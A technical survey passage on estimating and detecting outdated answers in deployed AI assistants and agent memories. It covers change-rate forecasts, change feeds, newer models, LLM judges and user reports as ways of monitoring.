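Recent work has applied the same idea to stored information, where the system records when it saved each item. The simplest version applies one decay rate to every fact. *Springdrift* (2026) describes an agent memory that, by default, halves the confidence of a stored fact every 30 days. After a year, an initial confidence of 0.9 has fallen to about 0.0002, whether the fact is a share price or a person's birthplace. In Karhade's retrieval tests, a single decay rate performed 18 times worse than no decay.

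*Chronocept* (2025) represents the validity of information as a probability distribution over time. The distribution can peak later, so information isn't assumed to be most valid when it is new. This would suit a notice about next month's road closure.

*Risk-Constrained Freshness-Aware Semantic Caching for Open-Web Retrieval-Augmented LLMs* (Mansoor, Ahmad and Yoon, 2026) uses different rates for different kinds of question. Its system, FreshCache, saves answers that a language model wrote from web pages. When someone asks a similar question, it reuses a saved answer only if it estimates that the risk of the answer being stale is at most 10%.

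The simpler version of FreshCache assigns each question to a class with its own half-life, the time in which half of the underlying pages change. The fitted half-lives range from 3 hours for fast-changing facts such as live scores to 22 days for "timeless" facts. With the paper's adjustment for answers and the 10% limit, even a "timeless" answer expires after about two days.

That seems far too short for a country's capital. It is so short because FreshCache counts every change to the text of a page. A small language model judged that only 34.3% of 396 such changes would make the saved answer wrong. The half-lives are therefore a poor guide to how long facts last, although they err on the safe side.

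A single rate per class also fits poorly over time. When Mansoor and colleagues set the rates from changes in the first hour and tested them after 24 hours, the pages behind 3.3% of the reused results had changed, compared with 1.4% when they used the same data to set and test the rates. Both figures are much lower than the 14.9% for a cache with fixed expiry times.

The simple version assigns the same risk to every question of the same class and age. A second version adds a small neural network that also takes into account the type of answer, how often the website changes and how volatile the people or things in the question are. It lowered the share to 0.1% after 24 hours and could safely reuse thousands of answers in classes where the simple version reused none.

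This shows that more specific information can do what a class average cannot. But the network learned from labels that the researchers got by fetching the pages again, and it worked best on websites and questions like those in its training data. It reused far fewer answers on two other question sets, and Mansoor and colleagues recommend the simple version for such unfamiliar questions.

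## Using the change rate of query topics as a monitoring signal

An operator can extend the discount for a single answer to a whole assistant by averaging the chance of a change over all the questions users ask. This average estimates the share of today's answers that are stale. Calculating it requires only the mix of topics in the traffic and each topic's change rate, which is how often the correct answers on that topic change per year, so the operator doesn't need to know the correct answers themselves.

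### Computing the expected share

The procedure has four steps:

1. Sort a sample of recent queries by topic, using an embedding monitor's clusters or a classifier that reads the questions.
2. Estimate each topic's change rate $\lambda_k$ from a source outside the model, such as a dated list of office-holders.
3. Measure the share $w_k$ of current traffic that each topic receives.
4. Combine these numbers into the expected share of stale answers $t$ years after the training cutoff, and repeat the calculation as the model ages and the traffic moves:

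$$S(t) = \sum_k w_k\left(1 - e^{-\lambda_k t}\right).$$

If a fact is equally likely to change at any moment, $e^{-\lambda_k t}$ is the chance that it lasts $t$ years without changing. With invented but plausible rates, a model 18 months past its cutoff looks like this:

| Topic | Share of traffic | Changes per year | Stale answers within the topic | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
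| Slow, such as geography | 70% | 0.01 | 1.5% | 1.0 points |
| Medium, such as heads of government | 20% | 0.25 | 31.3% | 6.3 points |
| Fast, such as football coaches | 10% | 1 | 77.7% | 7.8 points |
| All | 100% | | | 15.1% |

The estimate for the same traffic is 6.6% after six months and 22% after three years. If the fast topic grows to 20% of traffic and the slow one shrinks to 60%, the 18-month estimate rises from about 15% to about 23%, roughly as much as another 18 months of ageing would add. An alarm set at 10% would go off after ten months with the first mix and after less than six with the second.

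If ten percentage points of traffic move from geography to ancient history instead, an embedding monitor may raise the same alarm even though the expected share of stale answers has not changed.

The estimate assumes that every answer was right at the cutoff, so each topic's term should be multiplied by the model's accuracy on that topic at that date. If accuracy was 90% on every topic, the estimate falls from 15.1% to 13.6%.

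The formula comes from web search. Cho and Garcia-Molina, in *Synchronizing a Database to Improve Freshness*, define freshness as the share of a search engine's stored web pages that still match the live page. Measuring this exactly would require checking every live page, so they estimate it from change rates, and a copy of age $t$ is out of date with probability $1 - e^{-\lambda t}$. Weighting by use is nearly as old. Wolf, Squillante and colleagues (2002), in *Optimal Crawling Strategies for Web Search Engines*, measure a search engine's "embarrassment", which counts a stale page only if the search engine returns it, the user clicks on it and the page is wrong for the query.

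Cho and Garcia-Molina's results also help with planning updates. If a developer moves the cutoff forward every $I$ years and each model goes live on its cutoff date, a topic's average share of fresh answers is $(1-e^{-\lambda I})/(\lambda I)$. With yearly updates, the average share of stale answers for the first mix of topics is 6.3%. This rises to 10.5% if each model goes live five months after its cutoff, which is about the delay for Claude Fable 5.

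### Where change rates come from

Databases with dated entries are the most direct source of change rates. An operator counts the changes and divides by the total years of observation. For example, 90 changes of coach at 40 clubs over five years (200 club-years) is a rate of 0.45 changes per club per year. The rate depends on which facts are counted. Elbadry and colleagues chose their four kinds of fact partly because the holders change often, so rates from their data would be too high for most other questions.

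The change rate depends even more on which facts are included in the denominator. *Many Steps into One* (2026), a study of when AI agents can safely reuse stored reasoning, used dated Wikidata facts to reconstruct real changes from 1993 to 2016. It found an average of 43.6 changed answers a year in a knowledge base of 207,851 facts, or about 0.0002 per fact per year. But only 7,017 of those facts have a start or end date, and dividing by that number gives 0.006, about 30 times as much. An undated fact may be permanent, or it may have changed without anyone recording the date.

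Revision histories cover far more facts, but they mix real changes with other edits. In *WiDiff*, Cortés, Ehrlinger and colleagues (2026) extracted the changes to all 120.8 million Wikidata items up to June 2025. Of the actively edited items they examined, Jack London's novel *The Call of the Wild* had the most revisions, with 14,302. Its list of editions alone had 22,238 changes, while the answer to "Who wrote *The Call of the Wild*?" stayed the same. Editors also seldom record their reasons. Only 4% of the statements marked as preferred in Wikidata include a reason, and the most common one is that the value is the most precise, rather than the most recent.

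Revisions can be late as well as irrelevant. *Wikidated 1.0* (2021), an earlier dataset of the same history, reports that editors never delete the vast majority of statements. When they delete one after a long time, the fact may have just changed, or the statement may have been wrong all along without anyone noticing.

Wikipedia has the same problem to a greater degree. In the article histories that Karhade studied, the median lifetime was 43 days for an opening sentence and about ten years for an infobox field. If changes happen at a constant rate, opening sentences change 5.9 times a year and infobox fields 0.07 times. Most of the difference is presumably due to editors rewording sentences, so infoboxes are the safer guide to how often answers change.

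Repeated snapshots of web pages require a correction, because two changes between visits look like one. Grimes and O’Brien (2008), in *Microscale Evolution of Web Pages*, describe an estimate that allows for this. If $X$ of $T$ visits find a change, the average time between changes, in visits, is

$$\hat{\Delta} = -\frac{1}{\log\left(\frac{T-X+0.5}{T+0.5}\right)}.$$

If a page has changed on 60 of 100 daily visits, simple division gives one change every 1.67 days, while the corrected estimate gives one every 1.10 days. In hourly visits to fast-changing pages, fewer than 5% of the pages had changed every time, but up to 25% were estimated to change at least once an hour on average.

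Mansoor and colleagues used snapshots to fit the half-lives in FreshCache, their store of reusable answers. They ran a web search for each of 8,072 questions and fetched the top pages, then fetched them again after about 1 hour, 12 hours, 24 hours and 7 days. A page counted as changed if the text of its main part differed. The model for each class of question is the same exponential as above, with $\lambda = \ln 2 / h$ for a half-life of $h$. For a rough change rate for answers, multiply the page rate by the share of changes that, in their language model's judgment, would make the stored answer wrong:

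| Class | Half-life of pages | Changes that would make the answer wrong | Implied answer changes per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timeless | 22 days | 1 of 22 | 0.5 |
| Slow | 16 days | 11 of 53 | 3.3 |
| Medium | 15 hours | 21 of 104 | 82 |
| Fast | 3 hours | 42 of 126 | 675 |

Even the corrected rates are unsuitable for forecasts over months. At 0.5 changes a year, 41% of the answers about history and definitions would be stale after one year, which can't be right. That rate depends on a single case out of 22. The crawler also missed some fast-changing pages because live scoreboards blocked it. As a result, fast pages at first appeared to change less often than medium ones, and the week-long snapshot was needed to correct the order.

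The last source is annotated questions. Piryani and colleagues built RecencyQA by combining questions from three existing datasets with about 2,400 questions that Llama 3.3 70B wrote about real-world events. The same model then classified each question 13 times, and the most frequent class became the label.

An operator could convert each class into a rate of change, but a small error in the class can cause a large error in the forecast. An answer that lasts one year on average has a 78% chance of being stale after 18 months. If the correct class is "a few years", taken as three, the chance is 39%. The best model's 79% accuracy counts either class as correct. The rates should also vary with events. On questions whose class depends on context, Gemma 3 27B improved from 42% to 49% when given a short description of the situation.

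### What the forecast cannot tell an operator

For the first mix of topics, the estimate at 18 months is about 1,507 stale answers in a day of 10,000. About 777 of them are expected to be among the 1,000 answers on the fast topic, so a reviewer who reads only those would find about half of all stale answers in a tenth of the traffic. The estimate doesn't identify which of those 1,000 answers are stale.

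The signal also doesn't respond to an actual change. When Warsh took the oath on May 22, 2026, the expected stale share for a topic with 0.25 changes a year rose by less than 0.07 percentage points, as it had the day before. It would have risen just as much if Powell had stayed, so the general argument about label-free monitors applies here too.

Slow topics are the most dangerous in this respect. The 7,000 answers on the slow topic include only about 104 stale ones, or one in 67, so anyone relying on the forecast has no reason to check them. One of those stale answers could give an outdated limit for lead in workers' blood, which may do more harm than a hundred answers that name the wrong football coach.

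### Mixed topics and changes that come together

The formula assumes one steady rate per topic. Real topics mix facts that change at different rates, and using their average overstates how many answers are stale. Suppose half the facts in the fast topic change 1.98 times a year and the other half 0.02 times, for an average of 1. After 18 months, the formula predicts that 78% have changed, but the expected share is 49%, because almost all of the fast-changing facts have changed while few of the others have. Splitting topics more finely reduces this error but leaves fewer past changes for estimating each rate.

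Changes can also happen on a schedule. Wolf and colleagues found that page updates can differ greatly from the random pattern that the formula assumes, and they allow for pages that can change only at set times. Grimes and O'Brien found many pages that changed exactly every 24 hours, although their overall test for the random pattern was inconclusive. For elected offices, an operator should use election dates instead of a yearly rate.

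Medical guidelines show how far a steady rate can miss. McFarlane, Mercer and colleagues (2024), in *Lifespan of COVID‐19 living guideline recommendations*, tracked 1,182 recommendations from NICE, the body that issues clinical guidance in England. NICE updated or withdrew them at an average rate of 0.56 a year. Compare what that rate predicts with what happened:

| Days after publication | Updated or withdrawn, at a steady rate | Updated or withdrawn, observed |
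|---|---|---|
| 332 | 40% | 25% |
| 739 | 68% | 50% |
| 781 | 70% | 75% |

For most of two years the forecast would have been too high. Then a quarter of all the recommendations ended within 42 days, and it would have been too low. Some of these updates only fixed links or wording, so the figures overstate how many old answers became wrong. Recommendations about drugs lasted a median of 335 days, compared with 775 days for those about other treatments. None of these rates would suit medicine in general, since ordinary NICE guidelines had a median life of five years in an earlier study.

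When facts change together, a correct average can still be misleading. If an assistant gets 200 questions a day about one country's ministers, the formula might predict that 63 of the daily answers will be stale after 18 months. The actual number could be close to 200 if there has been an election, or close to zero if there hasn't.

*ViAdminShift* (2026) is a test set built on an extreme case, Vietnam's administrative reform of 2025, which merged 63 provinces and major cities into 34. Most people would put the name of a town's province in the slow topic, where the forecast after 18 months is 1.5%. The test set keeps the old answer for each place and uses places the reform did not change for comparison. It would therefore be a good test for any monitor meant to tell changed facts from unchanged ones of the same kind.

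### When the assistant can search

With live search, the age of an answer depends on the page the assistant finds as well as on the model's cutoff. Let $s_k$ be the share of questions on a topic that the assistant answers from search, and $o_k$ the share of those answers that are outdated anyway. The estimate becomes

$$S(t) = \sum_k w_k\left[(1-s_k)\left(1-e^{-\lambda_k t}\right) + s_k\,o_k\right].$$

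If the assistant searches for 80% of questions on the fast topic and 5% of the resulting answers are outdated, the total at 18 months falls from 15.1% to 9.3%. The log shows how often the assistant searches, but estimating $o_k$ requires labels.

$o_k$ may not be small. In *Stale-Document Poisoning* (2026), GPT-5.5 answered at least 92% of the questions correctly without search, but when given a single outdated document, it abandoned 74 of 83 correct medical answers. Other models did this too, though much less often on questions about software, so a single value of $o_k$ won't fit all topics. These tests supplied the outdated document on purpose, and a search engine will often return a newer one. Still, search can lead a model to give a wrong answer to a question it would have answered correctly from memory.

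### Feeds of actual changes

An operator can also subscribe to a feed that lists changes as people record them, such as Wikidata's live stream of edits. When an editor enters Warsh as the Fed's chair, a program can look up the logged queries about that post and flag every answer that still names Powell. A change rate can't identify those answers. The feed also passes the test that label-free monitors fail, because it wouldn't contain the Warsh entry if Powell had stayed.

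Feeds also have weaknesses. Wikidata receives 300 to 1,100 edits a minute, and Cortés and colleagues note that these include corrections, disputes and vandalism. A program that acted on every edit could flag correct answers because of vandalism. Any program that uses a feed also has to match each edit to the questions it affects, which is easier for "Who chairs the Federal Reserve?" than for a question about blood lead that names no country.

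Sources also differ in how quickly they show changes. NICE searches for new evidence every week, and took an average of 29 days after the event that prompted a review to publish the update or withdrawal, so a feed of published changes would have been about a month late. Tracking the prompting events would be faster, but some of them lead to no change. DBpedia, a database built from Wikipedia, publishes a snapshot every four months, so comparing snapshots misses any change that someone reverses in between.

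Software engineers face the same choice with caches, which hold copies of data for quick access. They usually give each copy an expiry time, much as a topic's change rate can set one for an answer. In *Revisiting Cache Freshness for Emerging Real-Time Applications*, Mao, Iyer and colleagues (2024) argue that expiry times can't practically keep data fresh enough for real-time applications.

The two signals work best together. A feed can cover office-holders and drug withdrawals, and change rates can give at least a rough estimate for everything it misses. The feed can also correct the rates. If the forecast for 200 posts is 63 changes and the feed shows 40, the operator should lower the rate for that topic, and perhaps for similar topics without a feed.

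### No test in deployment so far

Nobody appears to have validated a topic-weighted monitor on a deployed assistant. Neither the RecencyQA nor the FreshCache experiments test a drift monitor. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025), a review of how medical AI systems degrade, recommends retraining, search and links to live databases to counter outdated knowledge. These methods update the answers but don't estimate how many are outdated.

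Mansoor and colleagues ran the closest thing to an independent test of such forecasts, trying the simple version of FreshCache on daily questions about sport, finance and current events. Despite its 10% limit on the risk of staleness, 16.3% of the answers it reused were wrong where a new search would have been right.

*Many Steps into One* tested monitors for stored reasoning in simulations that replayed the real Wikidata changes. By the end, a method based on counters had left 84% of the outdated items in place, and a statistical change detector had left 37%. The detector did better on artificial changes, which typically altered 40% of the answers of one kind at once, compared with 3.3% for the real changes.

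A proper test would compare the forecast with labels for a random sample of answers each month. With 400 labels, the margin of error around 15% is about 3.5 points, small enough to distinguish 15% from 23%. But the forecast and the true share of stale answers both rise as a model ages, so a correlation between them would be weak evidence that the forecast works. The forecast would have to do better than one based on the model's age alone, by predicting which topics have the most stale answers and how the total changes when users ask about different topics.

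## Checking answers against newer sources, newer models and users

A change rate shows where stale answers are likely. To find out whether a particular answer is stale, an operator needs information that would be different if the fact had not changed. That information can come from a document written after Warsh's oath, a model trained after it, or a user who heard the news. All three sources can fail, most often because they are out of date too.

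### Assistants that can search but don't

The web is the easiest newer source to use, since most assistants can already search it. In *BlindToChange*, Phukan, Goyal and Pruthi (2026) tested whether eight leading models use search to find recent changes. They used Wikidata to find deaths and departures from office between February and June 2026, after the models' cutoffs, and asked a direct and an indirect question about each. For the computer scientist Tony Hoare, who died in March, the direct question was whether he is alive, and the indirect one asked for veteran British computer scientists who could write a foreword to a book. They kept an indirect question only if the model recommended the person in all three attempts with search switched off. If the model then left the person out when it could search, it had probably found the news.

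Nearly all the models found nearly all the deaths when they were asked directly and set to reason at length. On indirect questions about deaths, accuracy was lower by a median of 27.5 percentage points with the providers' own search tools, and by 40.5 points when the models reasoned less. For departures from office, the gaps were 15.0 and 18.7 points. These gaps are probably larger than they would be in ordinary traffic, because the filter kept only cases where the model was sure to name the person from memory.

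Most of the failures happened because the models didn't run a relevant search. Phukan and colleagues also gave the models the same search tool, which logged every query. In 13 of 15 combinations of model and settings, at least three-quarters of the failures on deaths involved no search that could have revealed the death. At the lower reasoning setting, Claude Opus 4.7 ran no search for 68% of the questions about deaths, but it was right 79% of the time when it searched at least twice. GPT-5.4 improved from 26.0% to 90.5% on a shared set of these questions when it reasoned more, but it then ran a median of 16 searches per request.

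A less rigorous test covers the assistants as consumers use them. In July 2026, Search Engine World's *AI Invented Zero Changes and Missed 242 Real Ones* put 50 questions to 15 assistants in German and English. The answers to 44 of the questions had recently changed, and the other six were controls whose answers had not. Of 1,500 scored answers, 242 were outdated or wrong, ranging from none of 100 for Claude to 52 of 100 for Copilot, which visibly searched the web. The published error rate of 16% includes the control questions, and the rate for changed facts alone is about 18%. No assistant invented a change in 195 control answers, but those answers cover only six facts.

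Search Engine World is a search-marketing site, and its author calls the counts directional. The counts also include errors other than stale answers. For example, Perplexity gave a figure for a German tax allowance that matched neither the 2026 amount nor the 2025 one.

In one test, ChatGPT gave the current tax rate for restaurant meals in Germany when asked in German and the old rate when asked in English. An operator could run a simple check by asking the same question in two languages and looking up the answer whenever the two versions differ, although matching answers may both be outdated.

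### Dated documents

A recent enough document can settle whether "Jerome Powell" is still the right answer. Finding one takes work, because a person or program has to locate a page that covers the exact fact and check that nothing newer has replaced it.

Some operators might only check that an answer agrees with the page the assistant retrieved. If that page is an outdated one from 2025, the answer "Jerome Powell" passes because it matches the page.

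Showing the checker a document's date may not be enough. In an experiment in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, four models received the same old document with two different dates for the question, one from when the document's advice still applied and one from after newer advice had replaced it. Changing the date alone made little difference to the answers. When the prompt also stated when the old advice stopped applying, Qwen2.5-72B switched to the new answer in all 50 cases, and Llama 3.1 70B in 47 or 50 depending on the format. The smaller models improved less. A checker therefore needs the date a document stopped being valid, which usually can't be found in the document itself.

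Some fields keep a record of which document replaced which. Such a record can mislead a checker if it has gaps, as Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, found with 48 internet standards that newer ones had replaced. They gave a language model acting as a judge an answer that cited the old standard, along with the titles, dates and abstracts of both standards. In some runs the judge also saw a line from the record of replacements. For 24 of the standards, the researchers had deleted the replacement, so the line wrongly listed the old standard as in force. The table shows how many of those 24 outdated citations each judge caught:

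| Judge | Both texts, no record | With the faulty record | With the faulty record and a warning that it is incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 5 |

With a complete record, the judges caught at least 47 of the 48 outdated citations, but a simple lookup would have caught all 48. A judge is useful only when the record doesn't list a replacement, and in those cases the judges caught fewer outdated citations with the record than without it. Changing the line to "no replacement recorded", which was true, did not reverse the drop.

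The warning worked for three of the judges but also led to more false alarms. GPT-5.5 flagged 8 of 48 standards that a newer one had amended but not replaced, compared with none when it relied on the record. Every such false alarm that the judges raised from the texts alone involved two standards with nearly identical titles, so they may have treated similarity as a sign of replacement. The real task is harder than this test because an operator first has to find the newer document.

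### Models trained later

A newer model can check an older one without anyone searching for documents. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, propose measuring how improbable a second model finds the first model's answer. For an answer with tokens $a_1, \dots, a_T$ to a query $x$, they compute

$$\mathrm{CMP} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_v(a_t \mid x, a_{<t})\right),$$

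where $p_v$ is the second model's probability for each token. The second model only reads the answer and writes nothing, which keeps the cost low.

Suppose a model trained through the summer of 2026 gives "Jerome" a probability of 0.05 and then "Powell" 0.98. The score is about 4.5, which clearly signals disagreement. A model whose training text ended in January might give 0.96 and 0.99, for a score of 1.03. That is almost the lowest possible score, so the stale answer would pass.

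On the MMLU test, this score detected wrong answers with a mean AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.59 for the first model's own entropy. Gorbett and Jana did not test changed facts, where the result should depend mainly on the second model's training cutoff. That cutoff hardly matters for most exam questions. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026), which discusses comparing models in general, argues that agreement is weak evidence that an answer is right, because models share training data, but that disagreement is a strong reason to check the answer.

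The newer model can help only with facts that changed between the two cutoffs. If the cutoffs are January and June 2026, it may catch an answer that became outdated when Warsh took the oath, but both models will miss a change in September. The measured cutoff matters more here than the declared one. A model may also refuse to answer questions about recent events. Pęzik and colleagues found that Gemma 3 4B refused 13% of questions about events after its measured cutoff, while Gemini 2.5 Flash refused 99%. An operator should treat a refusal as a reason to consult a document.

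Even a model trained after a change may rank the old answer higher. When Hossain and colleagues tested four models on 8,746 changes of office-holder, all four gave the older office-holder a higher probability in 53% to 54% of cases if the question had no date. Those cases include changes the models had learned little about, but starting the question with a date recovered many of the newer names, so a date would be a sensible addition to any question for a checking model.

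### Judges and answer keys that are out of date

Operators often use one language model to grade another's answers, but a grader with the same training cutoff will approve the same outdated answers. *CANDY* (2025), which tested how well models check Chinese misinformation, reports a 75% rate of factual inconsistency on samples of 200 time-sensitive items, mainly because the models did not recognise that their knowledge was outdated. *RealFactBench* (2025) also found that models were worse at checking claims from after their cutoffs.

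An operator can give the judge model a current reference answer, but the judge may not follow it. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, had 13 models grade answers strictly against a supplied reference, then swapped the reference for one that contradicted what the models had learned in training. On a set of questions that includes changing facts, GPT-4o's grading accuracy fell from 97.1% to 64.3% when the new reference was a random name of the same type, and from 98.0% to 89.6% when it was a plausible name. A real change of office-holder is more like the plausible swap, so the smaller drop is the better estimate of how much accuracy a judge would lose after one.

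The judges erred most when both the reference and the answer contained the new name. A judge trained before Kevin Warsh was sworn in might therefore reject his name as an answer even when the reference gives the same name. The effect was weaker for facts that change quickly than for facts that rarely change, where people are also less likely to suspect an error.

Newer judges may be better at this. GPT-5 lost at most 2.8 points on any of the four question sets. *Task Matters* (2025) warns that the bias could grow in stronger models, citing GPT-5.2's sensitivity to conflicting information, but it tested judges on only 50 examples. For short answers such as names, an operator can avoid the problem by using a program to compare the text.

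Reference answers can also become outdated. Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *When Benchmarks Age*, compared the answer keys of five popular tests of factual knowledge with what they found online in July 2025. Among questions whose answers can change, between 24% and 64% of the reference answers no longer matched. One key still listed China as the most populous country, although India had overtaken it. Depending on the model and the test, models were marked wrong on 8% to 24% of these questions because they gave the current answer instead of the outdated one in the key.

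These shares are probably somewhat too high. The program that looked up current answers was right in about 90% of the cases that people reviewed, so some of the mismatches are its errors. The 64% comes from a test of yes-or-no questions published in 2019, and so many answers seem unlikely to have reversed in six years. Still, the general problem affects any operator who builds a set of test questions once and reuses it for years.

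Grading against a current answer key can also overstate a model's accuracy. *Asking For An Old Friend* (2026) covers questions about laws amended after the models' cutoffs. ChatGPT-5.1 got the outcome right about 40% of the time, but its legal reasoning was never correct. Many questions had only two possible outcomes, such as lawful or unlawful, so a model could apply the old law and still match the key. The checker has to compare the cited provision as well as the outcome to find these outdated answers.

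### Reports from users and tools

Users' corrections are inexpensive for the operator and can arrive on the day of a change. How fast they accumulate depends on how many people ask. Suppose 1% of users who receive a stale answer report it. If 180 people a day get the answer "Jerome Powell", the operator receives about two reports a day about the same question, and a reviewer should spot the pattern within a week. If two people a day ask about the limit for lead in workers' blood, the first report arrives after 50 days on average. Reports therefore work best for well-known facts, which a feed of changes probably covers already.

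Users are also unreliable judges of recent facts. Someone who hasn't heard of Warsh may report a correct answer as wrong, or give "Jerome Powell" a thumbs-up. If the operator uses these ratings as labels, outdated answers can be recorded as correct.

Tools give a clearer signal in some kinds of work. When an assistant writes a program that calls a function that has been removed from its library, the program fails, and the error message serves as a label, so nobody has to write one. The assistant can then look up the current version. But the program may have failed for another reason, such as a lost connection, and a function whose behaviour has changed may run without an error. An outdated answer about the Fed wouldn't cause any tool to fail.

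### Outdated agent memories

Some AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, save the answers they work out and reuse them. Several of these systems keep or discard a saved item based on counts of its successes and failures. *Many Steps into One* shows why such counts can be very slow to reflect a change.

A saved item might fail 5% of its checks while its facts are current and 25% after some of them change. A simple counter adds one point for each failure, subtracts one for each success, and raises an alarm at a set total. After the change, the total still moves away from the alarm, by an average of $0.25 - 0.75 = -0.5$ points per check. If each failure adds seven points instead, the total falls on average before the change ($7 \times 0.05 - 0.95 = -0.6$ points per check) and rises after it ($7 \times 0.25 - 0.75 = +1.0$).

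A simulation with edited facts tested different counting rules on 156 outdated items. A random 10% of uses was checked against the current database. Rules modelled on two published agent systems, ExpeL and ACE, took about 4,000 uses on average to retire an outdated item, even with each delay capped at 10,000 uses. A detector with weights fitted to each item took 67 uses. Each outdated item produced about 1,350 wrong answers under the ExpeL and ACE rules and about 39 with the detector.

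At a 10% checking rate, 67 uses yield only about seven checks. Most of these items failed at least three-quarters of the time once outdated, which made them fairly easy to detect. If failures were reported in only 1% of uses, as with the user reports above, seven checks would take about 670 uses. User complaints are also neither exact nor random, unlike the checks used here.

An agent may have the new fact in its memory and still use the old one. Murshed (2026), in *StaleBench*, stored successive versions of real facts, such as a cyclist's old and new teams, and asked for the current one. A standard similarity search ranked an outdated version first for 53% of 468 questions. Sorting the two best matches by date put the current version first 92.5% of the time, but the old version usually remained in the results. One of the two models that read these results answered less accurately than it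 had without the sorting.

Overwriting the old version worked better, as long as the system could match statements about the same fact. A method that matched full names put the current version first for 97.2% of questions, but for only 16.9% when later statements used short forms, such as "Ebrard" for the politician Marcelo Ebrard.

Changes that a user only implies are harder still. In an example from *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026), a user who cycles to work later mentions a broken leg, then asks for help planning the week's commute. The agent should infer that the user can't cycle. The best existing model tested handled 55.2% of such questions correctly, and models often accepted outdated assumptions in a user's question. An operator therefore can't assume that an agent will correct its memory just because the newer information is stored there.

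### Combining change rates with dated sources

Change rates can guide where to look, and dated sources can show which answers are wrong. A monthly routine could have four steps:

1. Estimate the share of stale answers in each topic from its change rate and the model's age.
2. Divide the month's checks among the topics, with more for topics where the estimate is high or uncertain, and draw answers at random within each topic.
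3. Compare each sampled answer with a source that gives the current fact and a recent date.
4. When an answer is stale, find the other logged questions that depend on the same fact, correct those answers, and adjust the topic's rate if the forecast was off.

Take the invented traffic from the section on change rates, 18 months after the cutoff: 70% of questions on a slow topic with 1.5% stale answers, 20% on a medium topic with 31.3%, and 10% on a fast topic with 77.7%. An operator who can afford 400 checks a month might divide them in these ways:

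| Plan | Checks on slow, medium and fast topics | Stale answers found | Margin of error for the overall stale share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample of all traffic | 280, 80, 40 | about 60 | 3.5 points |
| Guided by change rates | 150, 170, 80 | about 118 | 2.1 points |
| Fast topic only | 0, 0, 400 | about 311 | no estimate |

The guided plan finds about twice as many stale answers as the random sample and estimates the total more precisely. The operator calculates the total by weighting each topic's result by its share of traffic. Checking only the fast-changing topic would find the most stale answers but miss any unexpected change in the other topics.

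Change rates also help an operator decide how far to trust an automated checker. Suppose the checker catches 96% of stale answers and wrongly flags 5% of good ones. It would flag about 60 stale answers and one good one among the 80 on the fast topic, but two stale answers and seven good ones among the 150 on the slow topic. A person should therefore review the flags on slow topics before anyone changes an answer.

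Phukan and colleagues recommend that an agent choose which assumptions to check based on how likely each is to be outdated and how much that would damage its answer. For example, a proposed speaker is unlikely to have died, but if they have, the recommendation to invite them is useless. Operators can choose what to check in the same way, while also considering the likely harm and how many people ask.

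Change feeds and failure reports can trigger a check between the monthly samples. No one appears to have tested the whole routine on a deployed assistant, but *Many Steps into One* tested part of it on agent memories. When the system received notice of half the changes and discarded the affected items, it still gave 325 outdated answers per 10,000 queries. Adding the weighted failure detector cut this to 28.

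The guided plan still checks rare questions on slow topics too seldom. With 10,000 queries a day, the slow topic receives about 210,000 a month, and the plan checks 150 of them. A question asked twice a day, such as the one about lead in workers' blood, has about a 4% chance of being checked each month, so the average wait is almost two years. An operator who answers medical or safety questions would do better to list the questions where a stale answer could injure someone and check all of them every month, whatever their change rate.
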